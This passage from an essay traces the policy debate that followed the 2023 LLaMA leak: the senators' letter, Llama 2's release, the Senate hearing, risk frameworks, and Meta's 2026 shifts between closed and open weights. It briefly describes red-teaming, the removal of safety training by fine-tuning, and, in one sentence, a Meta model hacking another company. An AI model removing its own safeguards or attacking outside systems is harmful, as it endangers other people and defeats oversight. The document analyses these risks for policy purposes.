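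Zuckerberg argued that current models were too weak to justify keeping them closed. He said LLaMA was roughly a tenth the size of the largest models from OpenAI and Google, and nowhere near superintelligence. "The equities balance strongly in my view towards doing this more openly," he told Fridman, as quoted by Analytics India Magazine. The magazine cynically concluded that Meta could be generous only because LLaMA was behind GPT-4. Zuckerberg left open what Meta would do with a model near superintelligence. That was the closest he came to answering question 6, on when Meta would withhold a model.

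The senators had already identified a weakness in the comparison with open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its developers can publish a corrected version, and most users want to install it. Meta can publish a safer model too, but a fraudster has no reason to switch to it. People can also read source code to see what it does, but nobody could do that with billions of weights. Outside scrutiny was useful because researchers found faults in LLaMA and models built on it, but it could not repair the copies already in circulation.

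Zuckerberg's argument about superintelligence also did not address the letter's subject, which was fraud, malware and harassment. Elsewhere in the interview, he shared the senators' concern about fraud. He named fraud and scams as near-term problems that AI companies would have to deal with, and worried that attention to more remote dangers might distract from them.

### Llama 2

About a week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report in The Information that Meta was preparing a commercial version of its next model. Goldman later described the debate inside the company. After the leak, developers and businesses had written to ask Zuckerberg, LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, for an open version, and the company's leaders discussed the idea in weekly calls. Some executives doubted that Meta could ever make money from a product it gave away. Others asked what the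 legal consequences would be if someone used the model to go on a hacking spree. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, favoured a wide release, and Zuckerberg made the decision.

Goldman's account suggests that the leak pushed Meta towards openness by showing how many people wanted the model. It relies heavily on executives who spoke in 2024, after the move to openness had succeeded, and who had a reason to present it as far-sighted. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the attempt to keep the first LLaMA restricted had "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

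Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, six weeks after the letter. It made the weights free for research and commercial use and offered them through Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face (Meta, 2023). The largest model had 70 billion parameters. Users had to accept Meta's licence, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Goldman describes this condition as aimed mainly at Meta's big competitors. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but the licence had restrictions and therefore did not meet the usual definition.

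The release included base models and chatbots called Llama 2-Chat. Meta first fine-tuned the base models on examples of good answers. People then compared pairs of answers, and Meta used their choices to train separate models that scored answers for helpfulness and safety. It then trained the chatbots further to give answers that scored highly. Meta also used red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that the red team had 350 people from various professions, who worked for months on subjects such as human trafficking and privacy violations. Outside firms did more red-teaming.

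Human raters compared Meta's models with other chatbots by judging their answers to about 2,000 prompts designed to elicit unsafe responses. *Llama 2* (2023), the accompanying paper, warns that the content standards used probably favoured Meta's models. Meta also published a guide for developers and a policy, which Confino (2023) calls boilerplate in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, that bans uses such as crime and warfare.

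These changes largely addressed the senators' complaints about the model's behaviour and Meta's documentation. Llama 2-Chat would be much more likely than the first LLaMA to refuse to write the note pretending to be from someone's son. But Meta also released the base models, which a fraudster could use instead if the chatbot refused, and its announcement describes red-teaming only for the fine-tuned versions.

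The senators had suggested tighter control of the weights, asking about API access and restricted environments, but Meta made the weights far easier to get. It authorised almost everyone to have them, which removed the problem of unauthorised recipients, but it still could not take the weights back. Meta now argued that openness was itself a safety measure, because developers could "stress test" the models and fix problems as a community. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had predicted in March that within a few years it would be obvious that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise", though his company sold access to closed models.

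Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, but did not publicly answer the senators' question about how many it had approved. It did not publish an assessment of the leak or set a level of capability above which it would withhold a model. Public accounts of its use of users' data conflict. Meta stated that Llama 2's training text excluded data from its own products, but Zuckerberg had told Fridman that the next version would use more data from Meta's services, and Goldman wrote that the undisclosed training data included Facebook and Instagram material.

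The day after the release, Clegg told the BBC that many warnings of existential threats concerned models that did not yet exist, Fortune (2023) reported. He was right about those warnings, but Blumenthal and Hawley had written about spam and fraud.

### The hearing of 25 July

A week after Llama 2 came out, the subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The discussion of open models is near the end of the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

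Blumenthal recalled the letter and said Meta had put out the first LLaMA "with not much consideration of risk". He acknowledged that the second version "had more documentation of its safety work", but suspected that business decisions were driving Meta's agenda. He did not say whether Meta had replied to the letter. Zuckerberg had openly acknowledged a business interest, telling Fridman that an open model would improve the company's products. A commercial motive does not show whether Meta had assessed the risks properly.

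Amodei's answer had the most caveats. He thought the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited" and was not sure he objected to those models. He worried about the next two or three years, when he expected the most capable models to give real help to people trying to make biological weapons. Because developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, he wanted Congress to challenge supporters of open models to find safeguards that users could not easily remove. Anthropic competed with Meta and kept its own weights private, so Amodei's judgement of the existing models ran against his commercial interest, which makes it somewhat more credible.

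Bengio took a harder line. He called himself a lifelong advocate of open source and said that only a tiny minority of such code was dangerous, but he believed that releasing dangerous systems made them available to "all the bad actors". Earlier in the hearing, he had explained that someone could take a public model that cost up to a hundred million dollars to train and cheaply fine-tune it to act as an internet troll. He suggested that governments immediately stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models. He also wanted the government to define what counts as dangerous and developers to evaluate future models against that definition before release. Such a rule would require the kind of assessment the senators had found missing when Meta released LLaMA in February.

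No one on the panel represented Meta or any other developer of open models, and nobody raised Manning's or Prakash's objections with the witnesses. Hawley unintentionally made the best argument for openness when he said in his opening statement that the true nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. Zuckerberg had given staff much the same reason for sharing Meta's models, although Hawley counted Meta among the companies he feared.

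Russell wanted investigators to be able to trace harmful output to the model that produced it and to that model's origin. He also raised the question of liability. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, he said, the company would be partly liable even if the packet carried a warning not to put too much in one place. Meta's acceptable use policy is a similar warning. The comparison exaggerates the danger of the models Meta had released by then, at least on Amodei's estimate, but it does not depend on the harm being catastrophic. A company might owe something to the victims of an ordinary fraud if it knew that its policy would not stop the people most likely to commit one.

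## The leak in the debate over open weights, 2023 to 2026

### Lessons people drew from the leak

Blumenthal and Hawley's letter implied a rule for gated releases. If Meta could foresee that one of its many recipients would share the files, it should have assessed the risk as though it were publishing the weights. Nick Clegg came close to conceding this in his later remark about Swiss cheese.

The rule is sound for a release on LLaMA's scale but too strict for a small one. With the one-in-a-thousand chance per recipient used earlier, the risk of a leak is about 63% with 1,000 recipients and 1% with ten. A developer who had to treat both as public releases would have little reason to share a risky model with ten trusted laboratories, even though they might be the most likely to find its faults. It makes more sense to multiply the harm of a public release by the chance of a leak. For LLaMA,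 that calculation requires the number of researchers Meta approved, which the senators asked for but Meta has not published.

The senators also argued that models must be tested before release because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make this case at greater length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They expect that some models will soon be dangerous enough for the risks of open-sourcing to outweigh the benefits, and they want developers to assess those risks first and consider other ways of sharing. Their argument does not depend on the LLaMA leak.

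Tests measure a model as it is on the day of release, so no test in February 2023 could have covered llama.cpp or Alpaca, which both appeared within two weeks of the leak. This limitation is a reason to test more thoroughly. A developer can fine-tune its own model for misuse and test the result, as OpenAI did before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

A Google researcher saw the leak as a reason for more openness. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reproduces the researcher's internal memo, which someone had shared anonymously on a Discord server. The researcher argued that the leak had given outsiders their first really capable base model, and listed what they had done with it in the following weeks, including the Raspberry Pi version and Vicuna. The researcher also argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage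 (a "moat"), and that Meta had gained the most because people all over the world were improving its model for free.

The memo is good evidence that the leak changed at least one insider's mind, but it doesn't reliably show what Google as a company thought. Patel and Ahmad stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later said he thought the memo was real but rejected its conclusions. Google has since published the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models, though nothing shows that the memo prompted this.

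The researcher also relied on GPT-4's flattering grades for Vicuna. Outsiders had made LLaMA far cheaper to run and adapt, but their models had not caught up with the best closed ones, as Gudibande and colleagues showed later that month.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a more systematic version of the objection Christopher Manning raised to the letter. It compares open models with a baseline that includes closed models and older technology such as web search. An assessor identifies a threat, works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences deal with it, then looks for evidence that open weights make it worse. The assessor also considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and sets out the uncertainties and assumptions.

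The senators gave the example of a fraudulent note from someone's supposed son. Fraudsters could already write such a note by hand or with GPT-J, and a phone call to the real son would expose it. To show a marginal risk, the senators would have needed evidence that LLaMA made such frauds more common or more successful, and nobody has measured this.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse and found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several. They took the danger from nonconsensual sexual images more seriously, which supports the senators' broader point about Stable Diffusion. They expected these assessments to change as models and defences improved.

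The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, contains the best reply. It warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one. If each of ten successive releases raises a risk by 5%, the total rises by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), although no single release looks alarming. Manning compared LLaMA with GPT-NeoX, and a later developer could compare its own model with LLaMA in the same way. The report proposes setting a level of tolerable risk first and comparing each release with that. Better defences could also keep the marginal risk low while models improve.

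So marginal risk is the right measure of what one release adds, but a poor guide to how much risk to accept in total.

### US policy

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, and the companies would have to test their models before deployment and report incidents. This would have required the kind of assessment the senators had found missing at Meta. But their example of a sophisticated model was GPT-4, and they did not mention LLaMA, so the leak plausibly influenced the framework, but this is not documented. The framework never became law.

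In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available. The term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The two larger LLaMA models met the size condition but probably not the risk condition. The order noted that people could remove the safeguards from published models but did not name any model.

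The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, carried out the study and received 332 public comments, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA compared restricting weights, monitoring the models and promoting openness. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. In July 2024 it therefore concluded that the government should not restrict weights at that time, but should monitor the risks and be able to act if the evidence changed. NTIA based this recommendation on the general state of the evidence, not on the LLaMA leak.

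President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but his government kept a similar policy on open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than NTIA by encouraging American companies to publish models, mainly so that other countries would use them instead of Chinese ones. It let developers decide whether to release their weights. The plan is a policy statement without the force of law, and the administration does not appear to have withdrawn it.

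Hawley and Blumenthal moved in the other direction in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, and would fine those who did not comply at least $1 million a day. The threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. LLaMA-65B needed roughly 5.5 × 10^23 by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token (6 × 65.2 billion × 1.4 trillion), so the bill would have exempted the model that first drew the senators' attention to the subject. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it is passed before then.

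### Meta's changes of position

In July 2024, Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open source alongside Llama 3.1. He wrote that open source would keep power from concentrating "in the hands of a small number of companies" (Fortune, 2025). Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* also quotes his argument that competition would stay so intense that giving away any single model would not hand rivals a massive advantage. In another passage it quotes, he argued that if everyone had similar models, large institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check. Zuckerberg also said that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

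He argued in the same essay that keeping weights private would not keep them from China, because models fit on a thumb drive and most technology companies could not stop a determined spy. He did not cite the LLaMA leak, though it would have been an obvious example, since Meta had lost control of a model without any espionage.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 publicly answered the senators' question about when the company would withhold a model. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack unless it could reduce the risk. It would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" such an attack if it could not reduce the risk enough. The framework covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and large-scale fraud. It also limited access to a high-risk model to a core research team, which rules out a gated release like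 LLaMA's. Meta wrote the framework to meet a commitment that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, not necessarily in response to the leak or the letter.

The word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on what other companies have released. If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model, Meta's model is no longer the only way to carry out the attack. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this weakness.

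Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025. In a letter about superintelligence, he wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* reported. Fortune pointed out that he had raised this possibility a year earlier, when he said on a podcast that a big enough change in capabilities might make it unsafe to publish a model.

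In April 2026, Meta replaced Llama in its AI app and website with Muse Spark and kept the new model's weights private. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it the company's first AI model without open weights, but Meta had never meant the public to have the first LLaMA's weights either. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes Meta as launching an open-weight Llama family in February 2023. Both articles omit the restricted access and the leak, which makes Meta's early commitment to openness look firmer than it was.

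Meta partly reversed course on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model with open weights, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. It published them on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). By then Meta had a better model, Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish that model's weights, and it does not seem to have released them since.

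| Model | Released | Status of the weights in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Never officially open, but copies remain in circulation |
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 | July 2023 to April 2025 | Open |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 2026, with weights in October | Open, as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Apparently still closed |

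Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) cites wider access and progress in safety research as reasons for the release. Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be open, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's current safety framework. The licence allows many developers to use the model for free but limits commercial use. Software that can run the model includes llama.cpp, Gerganov's program for LLaMA.

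Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta says it can run on two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. This requires quantization, because the weights would take up about 1,630 gigabytes at 16 bits. Meta itself quantized Muse Glimmer to four bits, so that the model needs less than 20 gigabytes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). In March 2023, outsiders had to quantize LLaMA themselves.

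### Why Meta changed course

The misuse risk that Zuckerberg cited as a reason for caution in 2025 explains Meta's later decisions poorly. If danger had kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, Meta probably would not have published an improved version six months later. The extra safety training might account for some of the change. But Zuckerberg told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks other people discuss (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). According to Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026), he announced the return to open weights only days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

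Zuckerberg takes misuse seriously in that essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, and that widespread access to models good at cybersecurity will help people fix vulnerable systems. He wants governments to control dangerous biological materials because he thinks that will be easier than controlling knowledge. If harmful examples emerge, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". Adjusting later is reasonable for a model on Meta's servers, but the senators' 2023 objection applies to open weights, since a new strategy would not affect copies that people already have.

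The need for revenue better explains the closed release. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, report that Meta had begun to favour models it could keep proprietary and charge for. This broke with Zuckerberg's 2024 statement that Meta did not need to sell access. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as a way to serve Meta's own products and compete for business customers. But a need for revenue doesn't explain why Meta then gave away Muse Spark 1.2, although the limited licence may let it charge some of the larger users.

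Competition is the best explanation for the whole sequence. VentureBeat traces Zuckerberg's overhaul of the AI division to the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025, when developers' enthusiasm for Meta's open models was fading. A closed model gave Meta a product to sell in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic. By August 2026, Meta's models still trailed theirs, and Chinese developers were publishing strong models of their own. Nolan suggests that openness could set Meta apart from its American rivals, reassure investors and win political support. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) also describes an attempt to distinguish Meta from those rivals.

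Zuckerberg's arguments changed in the same way. In 2024 he said that Meta would lose little by giving away a model because competitors would soon catch up. In 2026 he wrote that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable". Meta gave away Muse Spark 1.2 about six weeks after releasing 1.3, which preserved its newest model's advantage. Competition would explain this timing, but so would wanting more time for safety tests. Meta's internal discussions might show what drove the decision, but they are not public.

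European law is a less likely motive. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin notes that the exemption does not cover models classed as posing systemic risk, which would probably include a frontier release.

The 2026 essay mentions neither LLaMA nor its leak. It promises that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. In 2023, Zuckerberg made the decision to release Llama 2 himself. Under the new arrangement, the directors will have a formal duty to ask the senators' first question, whether Meta had assessed the risk, but the public will still depend on Meta to publish the answer.

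### Open weights at the end of 2026

Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States, a claim that does not cover Chinese models. In August, Nolan wrote that open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were getting uncomfortably close to the American frontier. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in September that Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of any current Chinese model. Constantin considered such comparisons hard to check, and Meta had not published the weights of Muse Spark 1.3.

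The Chinese models strengthen the argument William Falcon made in 2023, citing the UAE's model, because a rule that applied only to American developers would leave foreign models available. Zuckerberg makes a related case in his essay. He opposes restricting access to foreign models and asks Washington to remove obstacles for American ones, including limits on training data. He has an obvious interest in the second request. Neither argument shows that a particular model is safe to publish.

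At the July 2023 hearing, Dario Amodei asked supporters of open models for safeguards that users could not easily remove. The extra safety training in Muse Spark Open may not meet that standard, because fine-tuning can undo such training and Meta points developers to software for fine-tuning the model. Meta reports strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured, but does not say in its announcement whether they still work after someone alters the weights.
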